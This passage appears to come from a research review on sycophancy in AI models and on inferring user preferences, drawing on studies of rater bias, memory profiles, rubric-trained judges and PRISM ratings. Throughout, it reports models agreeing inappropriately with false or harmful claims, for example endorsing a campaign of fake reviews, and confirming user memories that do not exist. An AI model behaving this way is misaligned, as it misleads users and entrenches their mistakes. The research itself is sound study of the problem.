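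The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 answers. In all of the other 24, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so the rates it produces are probably somewhat too high. Comparisons between rates should be less distorted, since the same bias affects both rates.

The researchers applied the grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF (which Sharma and colleagues had used), Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer showed more of a behavior than the rejected one, minus the share in which it showed less.

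| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeability | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Raters tended to choose the more agreeable answer, but the gap shrinks to 2.3 points or less when only inappropriate agreement is counted. The last row covers the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. Chatbot Arena voters avoided answers with that mistake about twice as strongly as they favoured inappropriate agreement. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

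The averages combine kinds of claim with very different results. For valid factual claims, where raters had good reason to prefer agreement, the gap in agreeability was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, such as a tenant's claim that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews, the gap was +3.4 in HH-RLHF, +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

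The +23.4 figure is large but may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group of more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, a gap of this size would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Community Alignment has the problem too, with a gap of +10.1 for invalid factual claims among its American annotators.

Voters' preferences also depended on whether the user wanted criticism. In Chatbot Arena, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5) when users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, and preferred the more agreeable answer (+21.8) when users were right and did not want criticism.

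The differences between datasets may depend on who receives the flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, which may have encouraged its annotators to judge with more detachment. If this explanation is right, ratings from paid annotators understate how much flattery influences ordinary users. But the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't settle the question.

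The 2023 regression held other features constant but did not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The 2026 analysis separates them, but agreeable answers might also have been clearer or more complete, which could explain part of the gap. Together, they suggest that raters moderately favour agreement, mostly when it is warranted. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on it might learn to score agreement highly even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it.

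### Sources of sycophancy other than raters

Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The developers trained each model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally on preference data, and released a copy after each stage. The researchers tested each copy for giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions, and social sycophancy.

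By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Social sycophancy changed the most, rising from an average of 47% to 78% during imitation and hardly changing afterward. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons (by 4.2 points on average), decreased it in four, and left one unchanged. The researchers also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. For every model, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly came from the imitation stage, though this evidence is only suggestive.

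These results may not apply to models trained directly on users' reactions, such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Raters' tastes could also have reached the new models indirectly, if the example answers they imitated came from assistants trained on ratings. Still, the study weakens the common assumption that raters are mainly to blame.

Why an assistant flatters makes little difference when interpreting ratings. Users who like flattery will still give inflated ratings to an assistant that learned to flatter by imitating examples.

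Sycophancy can also come from written instructions. Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a description of what a good answer looks like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that an earlier study had catalogued from real conversations and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the grader favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite.

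The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training shifted it towards the ones the judge scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference is modest, but all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

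Emphasizing the values added only about 2 points compared with a neutral rubric. The effects of 20 randomly chosen values went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too readily, but not how often real rubrics do so. It also suggests that replacing people with an automated judge won't necessarily remove the bias from preference data.

### What a user profile adds

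A profile gives the assistant something to agree with before the user expresses any opinion. To measure the effect of profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented users. Each message is meant to get the assistant to endorse a doubtful or false claim. In one, a high school student has based a college application essay on a statistic about campus housing and mental health that the evidence does not support. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether they are on the right track.

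Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before it. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to about 29%. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were not simply reacting to the presence of a profile.

All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which almost never agreed inappropriately in either condition. An assistant can therefore have a profile without becoming sycophantic.

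The effect also depended on what came between the profile and the question. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.87 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics followed it. Without any profile, long conversations about personal matters raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user, while the scientific conversation lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversations seem to make models somewhat more agreeable whether or not they contain information about the current user.

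The user's manner had about three times as large an effect as the profile. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted and 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism.

These figures probably overstate the effect in everyday use. The invented users express their preferences more clearly than real people do, and each message was written to exploit that user's profile. None of the claims was fully valid, so the test can't show whether a profile also makes a model more likely to agree with users who are right.

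For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 students at American colleges and a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini. The students used it for their ordinary questions and sent 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writers to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at any fault by the writer.

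The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from the history. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
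| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile can't contain more information about the student than the conversations do, so information alone can't explain the difference. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. Consistent with this, how often a model agreed was not significantly related to how accurately it inferred the student's personality.

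ChatGPT-generated conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figures are less reliable because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers excluded 38% of the students' histories for that model.

The two studies suggest different reasons why profiles have an effect. In the test with 14 models, profiles had an effect only when they matched the user, whereas the students' results suggest that the instruction to personalize was responsible. The difference may come from the questions. The invented users' messages drew on details in their profiles, but the personal conflicts were unrelated to the students' histories, so a model could not have used those histories in the same way. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest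 increase of the models tested with the students, at 45 points, but its increase was only about 2 points in the other study, where it already agreed inappropriately with nearly half of the messages.

Jain and colleagues also studied a subtler effect, which they call perspective sycophancy. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But the better a model could infer a student's politics from the history, the closer its explanations came to the student's views. Explanations from a model with a very accurate understanding of the student's politics scored about a quarter to half a point higher than those from a model with no such understanding.

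This result suggests that inferring preferences more accurately won't always help users. Most confounds in the earlier sections cause harm by making the inference wrong, but here the model inferred the students' views correctly and used them to describe policy in terms the students already favoured. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. A student who wants recipes would probably want the assistant to use everything it knows about their tastes, but one who wants to understand a tax proposal may be better served by an assistant that ignores their politics.

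Software that manages an assistant's memory can also increase sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with and without four such systems, using 1,700 questions about 20 users. Of these, 400 test for sycophancy by checking whether the assistant accepts a false statement, takes the user's side in a moral dilemma, or confirms a memory that does not exist. A score of 100 means the assistant always resisted.

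With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 to between 37.8 and 44.4 on false statements, depending on the system, and from 83.4 to between 43.4 and 51.0 on moral dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash started higher on both and lost roughly 20 to 33 points. The researchers' main figure, a drop of between 26.2% and 61.1%, also covers irrelevant personal remarks and repetitive answers.

The questions about false memories are the most relevant to stored preferences. A user might refer to something they never told the assistant, and the assistant should say that it has no record of it. GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions fell from 68.5 without memory to between 22.2 and 26.8 with it. The task may be easier without memory, since the assistant can safely deny remembering anything. Even so, the low scores mean that the memory system did not stop the assistant from confirming things that were not in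 its records.

Hu and colleagues found that the models gave more than twice as much attention to retrieved memories as to the user's question, after adjusting for length. The systems also retrieved memories when none were relevant. This attention pattern is consistent with the sycophancy results, but it doesn't prove that the memories caused the sycophancy. The tests used single questions and synthetic data, so they provide little evidence of how users would react.

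### From a tentative opinion to a stored preference

The two halves of the problem can form a loop. Suppose the student says they might work better under pressure and wonders whether to leave most of the revision until the last week. The assistant replies that many people concentrate better close to a deadline, and writes a plan for the last week. The student agrees and says they have always worked best under pressure. The memory system then adds "works best under pressure, prefers to start late" to the user profile.

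The next term, the student asks for help planning a dissertation. The assistant reads the profile and suggests a late start. The student, who by now believes they thrive on deadlines, agrees. This seems to confirm the profile, although all the evidence for it goes back to one hesitant remark.

Even a tentative opinion from a user can make an assistant's answers less accurate. Sharma and colleagues added remarks to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2, while GPT-4 was the most robust of the five models. Current models vary just as widely. In the test with 14 models, some agreed inappropriately with almost no one, while others did so in response to about a quarter to a third of the messages from users who had invited criticism.

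Experimental evidence also suggests that people become surer of themselves when an answer mirrors their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about hypothetical conflicts, and in the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic answers judged their own behaviour to be more right than those who received non-sycophantic ones, by 2.04 points in the hypothetical experiment and 1.04 in the live one. They were also less willing to repair the relationship.

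This comparison can't separate a rise in confidence after flattery from a fall after criticism, and both may have contributed. The experiments also measured what participants believed rather than what they typed next. More confident people probably write firmer messages, but this is an inference.

The idea that assistants store these firmer statements as preferences is mostly conjecture. Companies reveal little about how their assistants build profiles, and none of these studies tested whether a memory system distinguishes an opinion the user brought to the conversation from one the assistant encouraged. The results on false memories suggest that assistants do not reliably track what the user said, but they concern answers to users rather than what the system writes into the profile.

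Experiments provide good evidence that a stored profile affects later answers, at least for some models. But the profiles in those experiments came from invented users or from two weeks of ordinary conversation. Nobody has shown that a preference the assistant helped create has the same effect, though there is no obvious reason a model would treat it differently.

No study appears to have followed the whole loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each model a fixed history and collected a single answer, and they note that real exchanges might compound the effects or produce different failures. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversation but tested the models only afterwards. The closest longitudinal evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which participants talked to an assigned AI system every other day for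 three weeks. The study examined how people come to feel about talking to other people. It supports the idea that sycophancy can have cumulative effects on users, but it did not examine what an assistant stores about them.

If the loop does operate, it could make an assistant much too confident. Suppose that after a neutral answer, 80% of students who really work best under pressure would say so firmly, and 20% of other students would too. The statement then favors the conclusion that a student works best under pressure by 4 to 1. Suppose that after an answer praising work under pressure, the figures are 90% and 60%. The statement then favors that conclusion by only 1.5 to 1. An assistant that starts from even odds, ignores its own influence and hears the statement after such praise in two conversations will calculate odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, that the student works best under pressure. The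 correct odds are at most 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and probably lower, because the second statement partly repeats the first.

An assistant can correct for this confound more easily than for courtesy. It can't observe how often a user would say thanks out of habit, but the transcript shows what the assistant wrote just before the user agreed. A system could therefore give less weight to opinions that users expressed only after the assistant had endorsed them. It would have to do this before updating the profile, because the profile keeps only the inferred preference.

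The loop can also change the user, which makes the error harder to detect. Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering a question, and a flattering assistant may influence the preference they construct. By the time the profile records that the student prefers to start late, the student may sincerely agree. Their stated preference and their choices would then both match the profile. The profile could still differ from their held preference if, for example, they didn't know that their marks had been better when they started early.

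Praise would not lead every user to make the firmer statement that the loop depends on. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 Reddit posts about sycophancy and their comments from the second half of 2025. Some users found the praise irritating. Others tested for it by proposing bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or putting the same question to a competing assistant. Praise might make such users trust the answer less. Other users, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation. Their warm replies may reflect a real wish for support, although these users may be at greater risk when the assistant affirms something harmful. Because the researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, the sample can't show how many users notice it.

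Several of the studies include proposals for interrupting the loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing an answer with the one the model would give without any context, which would show whether the profile had changed the model's conclusion. Letting users correct their profiles, which a later section covers, would help most when users still disagree with what their profiles contain.

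However, withholding information can also weaken useful recall. Hu and colleagues tried five methods of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The methods that reduced unwanted personalization the most, by up to 20.0%, often lowered the assistant's score on a test of useful recall, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall reduced unwanted personalization by no more than 6.7%. None brought unwanted personalization close to its level without memory.

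## What people say they want and what they reward

Asking users what they want before an assistant has influenced them is one way to keep its flattery out of a user profile. But people often reward something different from what they said they wanted. The student might say that a revision plan should be short and realistic, then give the highest rating to the longest plan. An assistant would write short plans if it relied on the statement and long ones if it relied on the rating, and either could fail to match the student's held preference.

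### Why statements and choices differ

People often don't know what influenced their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added several small studies. In one, 52 members of the public compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

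In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warm or cold. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had actually made the traits seem irritating. A user could make the same mistake about an assistant, sincerely reporting that they liked an answer because it was accurate when it seemed accurate because it was pleasant.

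Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by thinking of what would plausibly cause it. These explanations are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An answer's length is easy to notice, but "it was longer" doesn't sound like a good reason to prefer it.

These studies show that people can misreport their reasons, but they don't measure how often this happens. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness research and yet no experimental programme had continued it. However, the position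 effect has appeared again with AI models. When participants in PRISM-X ranked four models side by side, Kirk and colleagues found that the right-most one came first in 28.6% of trials instead of the expected 25%. That effect is much weaker than the one with stockings, perhaps because the models' answers really differed.

People also adjust what they say to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers.

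PRISM-X contains a possible example. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants' written wishes for AI models into 20 clusters. Several concern truth, honesty or good sources, and one concerns politeness, but none concerns praise or agreement. Yet the same people rated conversations 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each step up a ten-step sycophancy scale, when length and other traits were equal. They may dislike flattery and reward it without noticing, or some may enjoy it but not want to say so in a survey. The ratings fit both explanations, even though people's actual preferences would be different in each case.

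Questions about preferences are also more abstract than the choices people face. Someone can tell a researcher that thoroughness and brevity are both extremely important, and has to choose between them only when shown a long answer and a short one.

### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated actual answers. They used PRISM, the public dataset whose participants later returned for PRISM-X. In late 2023, participants rated how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. Each participant then held up to seven conversations on any topic, on their values, or on something controversial. The first message of a conversation went to as many as four models at once, and the participant scored each reply on a scale from "Terrible"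 to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to 21 models.

They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to match qualities from the survey, and five were features that the survey had left out. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rating:

*rating = conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + model + position + error*

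The conversation term gives each conversation its own baseline. It accounts for everything that the answers in a conversation share, so a generous rater or an easy question can't affect the weights. The model and position terms adjust for some models being better overall and for where the answer appeared on the screen. The weights then measure whether an answer that was, for example, longer than the others to the same prompt also got a higher rating.

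The table shows how many rating points went with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, when the other features were equal.

| Quality in the survey | Average importance | Feature of the text | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
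| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | +1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "critics" or "both sides" | +0.65 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the user's self-description | +0.83 |
| Not in the survey | – | Length | +5.56 |
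| Not in the survey | – | Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Not in the survey | – | Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Not in the survey | – | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Not in the survey | – | Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants about it. Its effect was modest compared with the gap between the best and worst answers, which was at least 52 points in half of the conversations. Adding all twelve features raised the share of within-conversation variation explained by the regression from 19.5% to 25.6%, so most of what made a participant prefer one answer to another was something other than these features.

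Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from a single model, and each standard deviation of length still added 1.84 points, so the longer answers didn't win only because better models wrote more. In these pairs, similarity to the user's self-description no longer made any difference. This supports a warning in *Drift* (2025), a study of personalization methods, that PRISM participants' self-descriptions may not match the preferences that guided their ratings.

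### Whether stated priorities predict the ratings

These averages could hide a close match between what each person says and rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore let the weights differ between people:

*weight for this person = average weight + γ × stated priority*

If γ is positive for safety, people who care more about safety also give more credit to expressions of caution. The researchers measured each priority relative to the person's other priorities because many people had rated nearly everything as important. The average γ across the seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, which rules out a large average effect.

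A count of phrases such as "consult a professional" is a crude measure of safety, and people who care about safety may not care about such phrases, so the mismatch is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues could check their measures because participants had also rated how well their chosen answer performed on each quality. Participants rated longer answers as more factual, but answers with a higher density of numbers and capitalized words hardly seemed more factual to them.

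The researchers then calculated a reputation for each of the 21 models, based on whether half of the participants had found its answers factual, safe or creative, and tested it on the other half. People who gave a quality higher priority did favour models with a better reputation for it. When the regression included both reputations and the original text measures, the average γ was 0.85 for reputations (p < 0.001) and 0.00 for the text measures. So someone who put safety first tended to prefer models that other participants had found safe, but didn't tend to prefer the answers with the most warnings.

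Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for this pattern. If people simply lacked insight into their own judgments, their priorities should not have predicted their ratings, however the researchers measured the qualities. The result for reputations counts against that explanation, but it is consistent with the more limited ignorance that Nisbett and Wilson described, in which people know they like factual answers but don't know what makes an answer seem factual.

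Poor measurement explains more. Most of the text measures were only weakly related to the perceptions they were supposed to capture. A combination of all twelve features, weighted to predict those perceptions, gave an average γ of 0.33, between the other two results. This order is consistent with the match improving as the measure gets closer to what people perceive, but the difference between the combination and either of the other results could be due to chance.

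Reputations also have a purely statistical advantage, because averaging the opinions of many participants removes much of the noise found in a measurement of a single answer. They also overlap heavily (the average correlation between them was 0.92), because a model that people find factual usually also seems helpful and well written. Two checks suggest that general quality doesn't fully explain the results. After the researchers removed general quality, the average γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly positive. When they paired each priority with the wrong reputation, such as safety with creativity, the average was −0.06. Neither check removes the advantage of averaging, so the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

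Preferences also depend on the request, so a user's single answer to "How important is detail to you?" cannot hold for every request. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt.

The analysis doesn't test for social desirability bias, which here would mean people exaggerating how much they value facts in order to look good. Comparisons between people would be unaffected if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, say ten points. But if some exaggerated more than others, their stated priorities would partly reflect that bias, and the link with ratings would probably look weaker than it is.

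### Concrete requests and reported reasons

Participants' complaints about length were a better guide to how much weight they gave it than their relative priorities for the seven abstract qualities. After each conversation, participants wrote a few sentences of feedback, which Chen and colleagues searched for requests for shorter or longer answers. At least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers more often in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers more often gave it more. The relative priorities added no detectable information about this weight.

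Taken at face value, the size of the effect means that someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would still reward length, by about 2 points per standard deviation instead of 5.56. Few people asked often enough to test this directly, but it suggests that people who sincerely ask for shorter answers may still like length, only less than others do.

This part of the study was exploratory. The search rules found only about a fifth of all requests, and about three quarters of the requests they flagged were real. Oddly, requests had no detectable relation to the weight on length in the conversation they were about. Participants wrote their feedback at the end, so they may have been thinking of later answers rather than the opening ones whose ratings were used in the analysis.

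The reasons people gave for a choice were closely related to the qualities they perceived in the answer, but hardly related to measured features of its text. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual (a standardized association of 0.55), while the association between stated reasons and the matching text measures was only 0.03. Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict this, since people can report the impression an answer made without knowing what produced it. The result doesn't strongly support their account, however, because participants gave the two ratings together, in similar words, and could have matched them for consistency.

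Training may help people name specific features they like or dislike. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with master's-level training in creative writing often cited the same passages to explain their preferences. Two objected to the same awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. This agreement makes it less likely that each reader invented a reason after choosing, but they may also have learned the same theory of what makes prose bad from their training.

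### What personal information adds to prediction

People differ in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23, in standard deviations of a person's ratings, and varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers on average. The weight also varied between conversations with the same person, again with a standard deviation of 0.17. With both kinds of variation included, shorter answers would have the advantage in about 17% of conversations, many of them with people who usually prefer longer answers.

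Identifying a particular person's taste is much harder. When the researchers estimated each participant's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations produced similarly low correlations even with real differences between participants built in, because a median of six conversations per participant is too few to measure those differences.

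The researchers also predicted which of two answers to the same prompt a participant would rate higher. A model that used no personal information was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added information about the participant or used a better model.

| Change to the prediction | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
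| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, matched with model reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the person had rated highly before | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| A more flexible model without personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

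An improvement of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Even the statistically solid relation between priorities and reputations was almost no help in predicting choices. Some information reduced accuracy because the model learned patterns from the training participants that didn't hold for others.

A developer with only a few conversations per user would therefore gain more from a better general model than from these profiles. That may not hold for an assistant with hundreds of conversations per user, or for answers that differ more than these did, which had a median length of 57 words. Accuracy on pairs also misses some benefits, since individual weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves but not of which answer would win.

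PRISM-X points in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned from each individual's ratings. In the four-way choice described earlier, participants picked the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems, because both used the same ratings to model people's tastes.

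*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) seems to show a much larger benefit from personal data. Sixty people answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (an average kappa of 0.14). A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, while a model trained on majority choices predicted the majority with 67.7% accuracy.

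The gap of 8 percentage points doesn't measure what personal data adds, because the two models were predicting different things. The method also favoured the personal models. Chung and colleagues checked each model after each of ten rounds of training and reported its best score on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs, a personal model can do well on one of these checks by luck. If the checks were independent, random guessing would average about 74% on the best of the ten, compared with about 55% on the 200 or so pairs used to test the majority model. Successive checks of the same model are far from independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it still raises the personal models' scores more.

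In this study too, adding readers' stated tastes did not reliably improve on a model that had only the reader's own choices. Again, the questions didn't fit the choices well. Readers rated the importance of a gripping plot and rich characters, but each extract had only 150 words, too few to show much of either. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that general statements predict specific choices poorly, but it doesn't show that readers misjudge their own taste in novels.

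### Whether a rewarded answer is a preferred one

There is a good case for trusting what people choose over what they say they want. Stating a preference requires no trade-off, and people may describe the person they would like to be, whereas their choices are responses to actual answers. In PRISM-X, training a model on ratings people had given two years earlier made it more popular with them than the generic model, while adding a description of them to the prompt made it less popular. On this view, the student who asks for short plans and rewards long ones likes long plans, and the assistant should ignore the request.

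However, PRISM-X evaluated the models with the same kind of evidence used to train them. Like OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update, its evaluation could therefore share a bias with the training, in this case towards long answers. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a profile, and each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, but the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage. The model with a profile was also a weak test of what stated preferences can achieve, because it was small and its prompt was not optimized.

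Choices don't all point to the same preference either. In PRISM-X, ratings agreed with how much people said they would pay for each model in 72.3% of cases. But people's behaviour in the conversations, such as which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to it, indicated the same favourite as their explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time. Ratings and engagement could both count as revealed preferences, but an assistant that learned from one would often draw a different conclusion from an assistant that learned from the other.

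Answer length is one example of how hard it is to infer the preferences people hold from what they reward. People may reward long answers only because they look informative. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, but nobody checked whether they were. If people reward length for this reason, a user who learned that the extra words added nothing would presumably want the shorter answer.

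But people evidently rewarded substance as well as appearance. In PRISM, the extra words probably did add something. The researchers who collected the data had told the models to stay under 50 words, so a longer answer often had room for another fact or example. A longer answer with the same density of names and numbers also contained more of them in total. The weight on length was higher for controversial topics and long prompts, where there is usually more to say, as one would expect if people wanted fuller answers when the question called for them. In PRISM-X, specificity (concrete and tailored content) had the strongest link to ratings of any trait at a given length, at 4.88 points per step, more than twice the figure for sycophancy.

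The rewards for length in PRISM are reasonable evidence that people wanted somewhat more than a few sentences, but poor evidence about the much longer answers that assistants can write without a length limit. The regression uses the logarithm of the word count, which treats going from 30 to 60 words the same as going from 300 to 600, and the data contain too few long answers to test that assumption. To find out whether people have the preference their ratings suggest, researchers would have to vary length while keeping the information the same. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people would state both abstract priorities and concrete preferences about the same qualities before rating the answers.

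## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

An assistant that runs no experiments can only observe its user's choices. Suppose a student used one every evening for years. Would even an unlimited record of the student's choices be enough to separate their preferences from the biases that affect how they choose?

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. With enough logged choices, the assistant can identify how often the student picks the longer of two plans, but it can't identify why without assuming something about how the student chooses.

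### Many preferences fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two parts. The reward *R* scores how much the person wants each outcome. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Together they produce the policy *π*, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

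*p(R) = π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy *π* perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward function *R* is compatible with *π*, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs *π*.

Suppose the student always picks the longest plan on offer. They may want long plans and choose well, want short plans but always choose badly because long ones look like more work, or not care and pick the longest out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1, and the assistant's odds never change, however many choices it sees.

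Researchers already knew of two milder problems. Doubling every reward changes neither a person's choices nor their ranking of outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. The observer may also have seen too few situations to identify the reward, and seeing more can fix that. But if the person is irrational, observing them in more situations doesn't necessarily help. An assistant that knows nothing about how the person turns preferences into choices can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does.

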